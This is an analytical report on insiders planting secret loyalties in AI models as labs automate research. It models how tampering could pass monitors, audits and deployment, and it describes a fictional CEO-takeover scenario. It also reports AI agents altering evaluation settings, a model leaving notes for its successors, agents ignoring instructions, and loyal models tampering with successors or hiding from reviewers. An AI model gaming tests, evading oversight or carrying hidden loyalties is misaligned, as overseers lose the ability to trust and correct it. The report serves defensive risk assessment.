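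People still have more influence over the direction of research. The evaluation nonprofit METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. But Anthropic said in June, according to The Decoder, that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of work. Both accounts could be right if people make few of the decisions but most of the important ones.

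A July 2026 study by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, which they summarise in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, found clear limits on how well AI agents do research by themselves. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. The papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day, and they ignored explicit instructions about how to divide their time. Both stopped with hours left and less than half of their budget for model use spent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it up. These limits may not apply to the best internal systems, since METR saw three unreleased Anthropic models that were better than any the public could use.

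None of these figures measures oversight. Nobody steered the 1,000 agents, but a classifier checked every command and file edit beforehand, and a separate monitor reviewed each action afterwards. Conversely, an executive could personally direct every step of a project that nobody else can inspect. An assessor who learns that AI writes 80 per cent of a company's code still doesn't know whether anyone would notice an improper order.

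### How automation weakens the sceptics' arguments

The reporting formula includes only people who see the evidence and understand it, and automation reduces their number even if the company lays nobody off. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading lab will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. Each human employee will then have far more work to oversee.

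Anthropic warns that its eightfold increase in code overstates the gain in productivity, but the volume of code is a reasonable guide to how much there is to review. Suppose a reviewer used to have a 30 per cent chance of questioning each suspicious change. If the reviewer now has an eighth of the time for each change, and the chance of questioning it falls in proportion, that chance drops to about 4 per cent. The probability that five suspicious changes all go unquestioned would then rise from 17 per cent to 83 per cent.

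Automation can also replace human accomplices. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations might be only in the "double digits". A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. An executive with access to those copies would no longer need to approach a skilled colleague, who might refuse or report him.

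At present this help is probably more useful for planting a narrow loyalty, because the insider can define the task and check the result. Planting a broad loyalty is closer to the open-ended research that the agents failed at. The insider would have no established method to follow and no simple measure of success, and he might have to rely on the agents' own account of how well the work had gone.

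The sceptics have less reason to trust testing when AI helps to write and run the tests. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people he meets at frontier laboratories and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI, and that they increasingly use it to write tests and check code as well. According to OpenAI, some of its agents changed the settings of an evaluation in July 2026. A good score from an internal test is therefore evidence about a model only if neither that model nor any system working with it could have altered the test. An assessor should ask who can change the settings and the scoring, and whether someone has repeated the test on a separate system. If the laboratory can't answer, its internal results deserve much less weight, even if it ran many tests.

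A compromised model could also influence its successor. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a loosely worded request. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model with unwanted goals would have ample opportunity to tamper with the next model's training if the developer had no safeguards. A model with a planted loyalty would have the same opportunity. Reuters has reported that an internal OpenAI model left notes apparently meant for later versions of itself, though nothing suggests that the notes served a person's interests.

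In the experiment with a fondness for owls, the trait faded over ten generations, but nothing was trying to preserve it. A capable loyal model might check whether its successor had acquired the loyalty and try again if it hadn't. Suppose each attempt has a 70 per cent chance of working. With one attempt per generation, the loyalty survives five transfers 17 per cent of the time. If the model can make a second attempt whenever the first fails, each transfer's chance of success rises to 91 per cent (1 − 0.3²), and the chance of surviving all five rises to 62 per cent (0.91⁵). The second attempts would also give reviewers more to find, so whether inheritance helps the insider depends on how closely someone independent watches the training of each new model.

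### A fictional chief executive

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from October 2025, describes a company where nearly all these protections have failed. In the summer of 2027, hundreds of thousands of AI coders do most of the research at the fictional company OpenBrain. Its chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He lacks the skill to plant a secret loyalty himself and doesn't dare ask his engineers, but he has private access to a model that never refuses requests and keeps no record of their conversations.

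The chief executive's main obstacle is the company's automated monitors. He already holds many permissions, and he persuades a few compliant employees to grant him the rest by telling them he is investigating spies. Copies of his private model then make the company's next model, Agent-4, loyal to him. Some monitors and logs pick up signs of this, but nobody puts the evidence together because secrecy has stopped the teams from talking to one another. The government later creates an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but by then Agent-4 is building Agent-5 and passes the loyalty on. Rival companies suspect the truth and get permission to audit Agent-5, but their own models are too weak to expose it.

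The story is an illustration, so its ending isn't evidence that such a plan would work. It depends on the assumptions that developers can give AI the goals they intend, that checking those goals is harder than instilling them, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its leader wants power. Its authors acknowledge that the first two assumptions are in tension, because a company that can't tell what goals a model has will struggle to know whether it has instilled the right ones. They also think many safety researchers would doubt that AI will reliably acquire the intended goals.

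The scenario helps identify where the plan could have failed. Even with an enormous AI workforce, the chief executive needed several employees to give him access. Any of them could have asked the board whether the investigation into spies was genuine. If suspending a monitor had required approval from two independent people, someone he hadn't chosen would have seen his request. A record he couldn't alter would have shown the oversight committee what had happened before the committee existed.

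The authors believe that a sufficiently concerned government could prevent this kind of plot, and considerably more easily than it could prevent AI from developing dangerous goals by itself. They want tamper-proof oversight of everyone at AI companies by the time models can conceal their goals and shape their successors. They also want the models inside the company to follow the published specification, and ideally a monitoring system that no single person or AI fully understands.

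Members of the project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming that AI doesn't take over on its own. These guesses include the chance that a leader tries at all and aren't limited to secret loyalties. The project members share Filan's doubt about trusting the model, because from outside, a plot using a loyal AI would look the same as one in which the AI was exploiting the chief executive and would later turn on him.

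### How automation could help defenders

People can't read everything that a large laboratory produces, but AI reviewers might be able to. In the 1,000-agent experiment, automated checks covered every action, while a human team could have examined only a small sample. If a laboratory checked its datasets, training code and changes to weights as completely, an insider could no longer count on their work going unreviewed.

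METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviewed another's actions for signs that it was secretly pursuing an extra task. The reviewer's accuracy depended partly on the relative strength of the two models. A laboratory that gives researchers its newest model and leaves an older one to monitor its use may therefore be weakening its defences with each generation.

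Someone must also act on what the reviewers find. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviews identified many of the flaws that human experts later criticised, but the agents mostly added caveats and continued. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents also gave too much weight to their most lenient reviewing tool. A laboratory could make the same mistake by letting a project's leader choose which warnings to take seriously. Warnings about training should go to a group that can stop the work and doesn't answer to that leader.

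Models may also refuse to take part. Secretly favouring an insider would break a published specification, so a model that follows the specification should decline. It could also alert a human if the laboratory had given it a way to do so. This might deter an engineer who has access only to ordinary models, but it offers less protection against people who can use "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safeguards. Transformer notes that researchers often use them during evaluations. A laboratory could keep these models for that purpose but record every session and restrict who can start one.

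Banerjee proposes watching the people who direct automated researchers. He expects an insider to use these systems, so the plot would have to begin with a person's message to one of them, written in ordinary language or something close to it and specific enough for the system to carry out. Banerjee thinks the sender probably couldn't disguise the message easily. Such messages should stay readable even if the work of very advanced AI becomes too complex for people to follow.

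Suppose a laboratory's 2,000 technical staff each give AI systems 100 instructions a day. People couldn't study all 200,000, but an AI reviewer could. If it wrongly flagged one innocent instruction in 10,000, investigators would have about 20 false alarms a day. If an insider had to give ten instructions that could expose the plan, and the reviewer had an independent 20 per cent chance of recognising each, it would catch at least one 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Even a reviewer that missed most such instructions could therefore be a serious obstacle, provided that it saw every instruction.

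This defence works best against the original insider. Once a secretly loyal model is helping to build its successors, it may need no further human instructions, so the logs for later generations could show nothing suspicious. The laboratory therefore needs to start recording orders before its models can do this work, and to keep the records for as long as it uses any descendant of those models. The records would also describe employees' work in great detail, and a chief executive who could search them freely might use them to find the people most likely to report him.

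### When all the reviewers share a weakness

AI reviewers protect a laboratory much less if one person controls them. Someone who can switch off the reviewers, rewrite their instructions or decide who receives their warnings can defeat a thousand of them as easily as one. With human staff, he would have to persuade or remove many people, some of whom would remember what he had done. The laboratory can restore some of that difficulty by dividing control of the AI reviewers among people who don't share a manager and sending a copy of each warning outside the company.

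The reviewers may also descend from the same compromised model. Suppose four AI reviewers examine a new model, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting a secret loyalty. All four would miss it only 6 per cent of the time. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that they share an ancestor with the same loyalty and will all conceal it. The chance that the loyalty gets through becomes

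0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁴ = 25%

which is four times as high. Even a hundred more reviewers from that family couldn't reduce the figure below 20 per cent.

A laboratory can use rival companies' models for some of the checking, but it may not want to show them its most valuable secrets. It could keep an older model whose history it trusts, though METR's experiment suggests that an old reviewer might struggle with much stronger systems. Human experts could examine a random sample of the changes AI reviewers approved. Even a small sample would be useful if nobody could predict or influence it, because repeated disagreement between the experts and the AI reviewers would be a reason to investigate the whole model family.

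Automated research with few human overseers is therefore most dangerous when the same people or models control both the work and the checks. If the checks are independent, automation could make tampering harder than it is today. A laboratory where AI writes all the code but which has separate, well-protected reviewers might be safer than one where people write half the code and nobody reads the training data.

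### Other conditions and how to recognise them

An assessor can see where each condition matters by going through the four steps in the formula for a successful attempt: entering the model, surviving training, passing inspection and reaching deployment. The signs in the table warrant further questions, but none would prove tampering.

| Condition | Steps it makes easier for the insider | What an outsider could observe |
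|---|---|---|
| AI does most research, with few independent overseers | Entering, surviving and passing | How many people can inspect the work, and whether they can stop it |
| One person or model family controls the reviewers | Passing | Who can change the monitors, and which models do the checking |
| Executives are exempt from controls | Entering, passing and deployment | Whether the rules name any exceptions, and whether assessors can see how often leaders use them |
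| Strict secrecy separates teams | Entering and passing, though it can also stop insiders preparing for tests | Whether an independent group can see every team's records |
| One project is far ahead | Passing and deployment | Gaps between rivals' models, and how long the best model stays internal |
| A foreign state backs the insider | Mainly entering | Very little, apart from arrests and official warnings |
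| There are no tamper-proof records | Entering and passing | Whether an outside body has verified the records |

Exemptions for executives become more dangerous as a company automates. Banerjee expects senior executives and technical leaders to be among the last people AI replaces. If ten executives and 200 technical staff can now direct training, the executives are about 5 per cent of that group. If automation reduces the technical staff to 20, the executives become a third of it. Banerjee and Aarne compare the danger to the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron, where they think concentrated power without accountability created substantial risk. The Volkswagen case is particularly relevant because the company cheated on the tests that regulators relied on.

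Secrecy also limits what people outside the company can learn about the other conditions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's cofounder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

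That is a respectable reason, but the public still gets a less accurate picture. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in the private version it thought it plausible that AI had. An assessor who relied on the public version would have been too confident that an important threshold had not yet been crossed.

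Regulators may not see much more. California's law requires the largest developers to report to the state, usually every three months, on the risks of using their models internally. According to Transformer, these reports are confidential, the law sets no minimum standard for them, and a single adviser has the job of reviewing them. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans. Such an audit could reveal an exemption for an executive, but only if the company's plan forbids such exemptions.

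Automation could help one project get too far ahead for rivals' models to check its work. If a company started three months ahead of a rival and improved twice as fast, its lead after a year would equal 15 months of progress at the rival's pace. Rivals may accelerate too. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes Google's cofounder Sergey Brin as saying in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning that its models were helping to create their successors. An outsider who compares only released models could miss a growing gap, because the leader may keep its best model for internal use.

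A foreign state's backing mainly helps an insider plant the loyalty, because his colleagues never see the work done outside the laboratory. It does little to get the model approved for release, unless the state has also recruited someone involved in that decision. As Banerjee and Aarne note, a state has to consider diplomatic damage and retaliation if investigators trace the attempt back to it, and even a rich state can't pursue every target. Automation may make state backing less important, because an insider who can direct thousands of AI researchers has less need of a foreign government's engineers.

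Without tamper-proof records, a secret loyalty is easier to plant and harder to find, and there may be little time left to build such records. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports that the company plans to have taken specific steps by then to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

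Records that begin after a laboratory has automated its research cover only what happened from then on. If the first recorded model already had a secret loyalty, the auditors would be starting from a compromised model even if every later entry were accurate. They would have to examine that model as thoroughly as if it had no recorded history, and their best evidence would be any older weights and training data the company had kept.

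## A worked estimate for three kinds of laboratory

This section puts numbers into the formula for a successful attempt to plant a broad loyalty. The loyalty must enter the model unnoticed, take hold and survive later training, pass inspection, and then reach deployment where it matters and stay hidden. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study, and someone else weighing the same evidence could defend quite different ones.

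Rough numbers can still help people find where they disagree. EleutherAI, a research group, makes this argument about models of AI takeover, a different risk. Disputes often stall on competing intuitions, but with an explicit model people can identify smaller questions and see how much each answer would change the outcome. Two people who disagree about secret loyalties might find that they differ only on whether a chief executive could skip the audit.

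### The three laboratories

In the staffed laboratory, a large human staff does most of the research, and the training records are incomplete. In the unguarded laboratory, AI does nearly all the research, few people oversee it, and executives are exempt from the controls. The guarded laboratory is just as automated, but it has tamper-proof records, approval by more than one person, and independent audits, and its controls apply to executives.

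| Step | Staffed | Unguarded | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters unnoticed | 0.2: the insider needs skilled help, and colleagues may question the data | 0.8: AI agents do the work on an executive's orders | 0.15: someone else must approve each change, and nobody can erase the record |
| Takes hold and survives | 0.3: people would have to invent a method that nobody has demonstrated | 0.7: agents can try many versions and repair failures | 0.7: the agents are equally skilled |
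| Passes inspection | 0.3: a broad loyalty gives testers many chances to see it | 0.7: the insider can study the tests or influence the reviewers | 0.2: outsiders choose their own tests and can read the training data |
| Reaches deployment where it matters and stays hidden | 0.3: the altered version must become the main model, which many people then watch | 0.6: executives control the release, and few people watch the model at work | 0.4: independent approval and monitoring help, but customers rely heavily on the model |
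| Chance of success | About 0.5% | About 24% | About 0.8% |

The calculations are:

Staffed: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0054

Unguarded: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.2352

Guarded: 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.0084

About one attempt in 185 would therefore succeed at the staffed laboratory, one in four at the unguarded one and one in 119 at the guarded one.

The low figure for a secret loyalty entering the staffed laboratory's model reflects a common sceptical argument. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he can't think of a plausible corporate plot, because it would need the cooperation of the chief executive, several members of the alignment team, and security staff who ought to notice unauthorised changes to the AI's values. He compares it to a hospital's chief executive getting doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. The comparison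 suits a laboratory where people do the work, but it is much weaker where AI agents have replaced most of them.

No laboratory is known to match the unguarded one, but some of its features already exist. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50. People still decide whether to start a costly training run or release a model. The leading companies expect AI to be developing its own successors, without human direction or review, between 2027 and 2028.

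Pistillo and colleagues worry about AI with unwanted goals of its own, not about insiders, but an insider who directs the agents would benefit from the same lack of human review. They also note that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from some that researchers had trained to misbehave. This somewhat supports the estimate of 0.7 for passing inspection at the unguarded laboratory.

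The figure of 0.7 for the loyalty taking hold and surviving has the least support. It depends on the assumption that AI researchers will solve a training problem that is still open. The guarded laboratory has the same figure because its safeguards would not make the training itself harder. This probably overstates the insider's chances there, since repeated experiments would leave entries in records he couldn't alter.

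### Where the 44-fold difference comes from

An attempt is about 44 times as likely to succeed at the unguarded laboratory as at the staffed one. Dividing each of the unguarded laboratory's inputs by the staffed laboratory's shows how much each step contributes:

4 (entering) × 2.3 (surviving) × 2.3 (inspection) × 2 (deployment) ≈ 44

Entering the model contributes most, but if the two laboratories were equally good at preventing it, there would still be an 11-fold difference.

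The absolute estimates depend heavily on how hard it is to train a broad loyalty, which is an unresolved technical question. Much of the comparison between laboratories holds without an answer, because it depends mostly on who can see and stop the work. If the chance of the loyalty taking hold were 1 in 100 at both laboratories, an attempt would succeed 0.02 per cent of the time at the staffed laboratory and 0.3 per cent of the time at the unguarded one, which is still about 19 times as often.

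Because the inputs multiply, the risk also rises more in the later stages of a laboratory's automation than in the earlier ones. A laboratory halfway between the staffed and unguarded ones on every input would have a risk of 5.6 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.45). The first half of the change would add about 5 percentage points and the second half about 18. Banerjee's October 2025 post, *Secretly loyal AIs*, gives a practical reason to expect a similar pattern. While AI can do only part of the research, an insider may find an attempt too risky because too many people who might report him are still involved. A laboratory that saw little danger halfway through automation could therefore be wrong to expect little danger in the second half.

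The next table shows what would happen if the unguarded laboratory adopted one of the guarded laboratory's inputs and changed nothing else.

| Safeguard restored | Input that changes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 23.5% |
| Tamper-proof records, checked as training proceeds | Entering: 0.8 to 0.15 | 4.4% |
| Independent audits | Inspection: 0.7 to 0.2 | 6.7% |
| Multi-person approval of releases | Deployment: 0.6 to 0.4 | 15.7% |
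| All three | All of the above | 0.8% |

Tamper-proof records reduce the risk most, but the table probably makes each safeguard look better than it would be alone. If nobody could refuse a suspicious change, the records might only help investigators afterwards. If the change then had a 0.4 chance of entering instead of 0.15, the risk would be 11.8 per cent. If audits without reliable records left a 0.4 chance of passing inspection, the risk would be 13.4 per cent. A laboratory that can adopt only two of the safeguards should probably choose records and audits, which together would bring the risk down to 1.3 per cent.

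An exemption for executives could undo much of this. Suppose the guarded laboratory let its executives bypass every safeguard, and executives made one attempt in ten. Their attempts would succeed as often as at the unguarded laboratory, so the average would be

0.1 × 23.5% + 0.9 × 0.84% ≈ 3.1%

which is nearly four times the laboratory's original figure. If executives made half of the attempts, the average would be about 12 per cent.

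### A narrow loyalty at the staffed laboratory

A narrow loyalty is easier to train and to get past testers, and Lamerton and Roger have already managed both with small models and black-box audits. An assessor might therefore raise the chance of taking hold at the staffed laboratory from 0.3 to 0.8, and the chance of passing inspection from 0.3 to 0.7:

0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 3.4%

That is about six times the figure for a broad loyalty. The chance of entering stays at 0.2, although a narrow loyalty may need less data and attract less attention. The last input stays at 0.3 for a different reason than before. A narrow loyalty is more likely to stay hidden, but the situation the insider planned for may never arise.

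A narrow loyalty is more likely to succeed than a broad one, but the stakes are usually smaller because the insider has to choose the circumstances or the actions in advance. With these figures, a successful narrow loyalty would have to do about a sixth as much damage as a successful broad one to cause the same expected harm per attempt. Corrupting a few port tenders would do far less than a sixth of the harm of a coup.

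The exceptions are narrow behaviours in products that millions of people use. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a compromised coding agent in 2028 that adds security flaws only to American software. The developer takes nine months to find out, and by then banks, government agencies and defence contractors have installed so much suspect code that they have to rebuild years of work. An assessor should therefore ask how many important decisions a narrow loyalty could affect, as well as how freely the model could act.

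### Published estimates

No published source appears to estimate the chance that an insider's attempt to plant a secret loyalty would succeed. Banerjee and Aarne describe likelihoods only in words, and mostly rate how likely different groups are to try. Other writers give probabilities for larger events.

| Source | Estimate | Why it isn't comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson on AXRP | 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States | Includes open loyalties and the chance that nobody tries |
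| Davidson, according to The Cognitive Revolution | 10% for AI-enabled coups over 30 years | Covers three risk factors, not only secret loyalties |
| AI Futures Project | 2% to 20% that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, if AI doesn't take over | Includes the chance that a leader tries, and other methods |
| Astral Codex Ten | 30% that AI permanently limits humanity's potential, if it doesn't eliminate humanity | Also covers partly misaligned AI, bioweapons and nuclear war |

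The closest match for a conditional estimate is Davidson's rough 40 per cent chance that a leader's plan would work once the leader had decided to carry it out. That is higher than the 24 per cent for the unguarded laboratory, even though Davidson's figure also covers getting the loyalty into military systems. Both numbers are guesses, so the difference is weak evidence about whether either is too high.

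A successfully planted loyalty might still fail to bring its principal to power. In the comments on the AI Futures Project scenario, one reader thought a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator were very low and doubted that subtle help from a loyal model could raise them more than tenfold, so success would remain unlikely. The reader later accepted that the plan would probably work if the AI's political skill far exceeded any human's. If a loyal model at the unguarded laboratory had a one in ten chance of putting its principal in power, the chance that an attempt leads to a coup would fall from 24 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

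### Why the steps can't be treated separately

Multiplying the inputs is correct only if each one is estimated for insiders who have already got past the earlier steps. Those insiders are atypical, because the authority that helped them alter the training data may also help them with the tests and the release. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* points out that good monitoring can restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, but that an attacker with access to the training process could compromise the monitor too.

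Ignoring this can make the estimate much too low. Suppose that one insider in ten at the staffed laboratory is senior enough to have a 0.9 chance at each of three steps: entering, inspection and deployment. The other nine have chances of 0.12, 0.23 and 0.23. Averaged over all ten, the inputs are almost the same as before, at about 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. With the chance of taking hold still at 0.3 for everyone, the probability of success becomes

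0.1 × (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9) + 0.9 × (0.12 × 0.3 × 0.23 × 0.23) ≈ 2.4%

instead of 0.5 per cent. The senior tenth would account for 93 per cent of the successes. A laboratory that tested its defences only against junior engineers would miss nearly all of the danger. An assessor should make a separate estimate for each kind of insider and combine them afterwards.

### Whether and how often insiders try

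The estimates also leave out the chance that someone makes an attempt, which is probably higher where success is more likely. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that executives may face unprecedented temptation when AI suddenly becomes much more capable, for instance because it has begun to improve itself. If the chance of an attempt were 1 per cent at the staffed laboratory and 10 per cent at the unguarded one, the overall risks would be about 0.005 per cent and 2.4 per cent, and the difference between them would grow from 44-fold to more than 400-fold.

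The risk grows with repeated attempts. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 5 per cent at the staffed laboratory, 8 per cent at the guarded one and 93 per cent at the unguarded one. So even a good laboratory can't ignore a risk of less than 1 per cent per attempt, especially if several foreign states are trying to recruit its staff.

How far one insider's attempts add up depends on what happens when he fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt leaves him free to try again with probability *s*, his chance of eventually succeeding is

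*p* ÷ (1 − *s*(1 − *p*))

If half of an insider's failed attempts at the staffed laboratory led to his dismissal, he would eventually succeed about 1.1 per cent of the time, no matter how long he kept trying. At the unguarded laboratory, if only one failure in ten led to dismissal, he would eventually succeed 75 per cent of the time. A laboratory that deletes a suspicious dataset without finding out who added it gives up much of the protection that dismissal provides.

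### How uncertain the inputs are

Small errors in the inputs can combine into a large error in the result. Halving every input for the staffed laboratory would lower the chance of success to 0.03 per cent, and doubling every input would raise it to 8.6 per cent. With a range this wide, an assessor shouldn't treat 0.5 per cent as different from 0.8 per cent, or conclude that the staffed laboratory is safer than the guarded one.

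Laboratories could replace some of the guesses with measurements. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known bad samples to check whether data filters catch them. They also want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies' teams test laboratories' security and private specialists try to poison frontier models. These exercises would provide evidence about the chances of getting in and of passing inspection. They would provide less evidence about whether a broad loyalty could survive training, unless somebody first worked out how to create one, and they could not test whether it would stay hidden for years after release.

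A few trials would not be enough for a precise estimate. If authorised staff at the guarded laboratory tried 20 times to slip an alteration into a test model and three attempts went unnoticed, the observed rate would be 15 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 3 to 38 per cent. With the other inputs unchanged, the overall estimate could range from 0.2 to 2.1 per cent. If 15 of 100 attempts went unnoticed, the range would narrow to between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent. The trials would also have to include people with an executive's authority, since a low rate among ordinary staff would be almost no evidence about someone who can change the rules.
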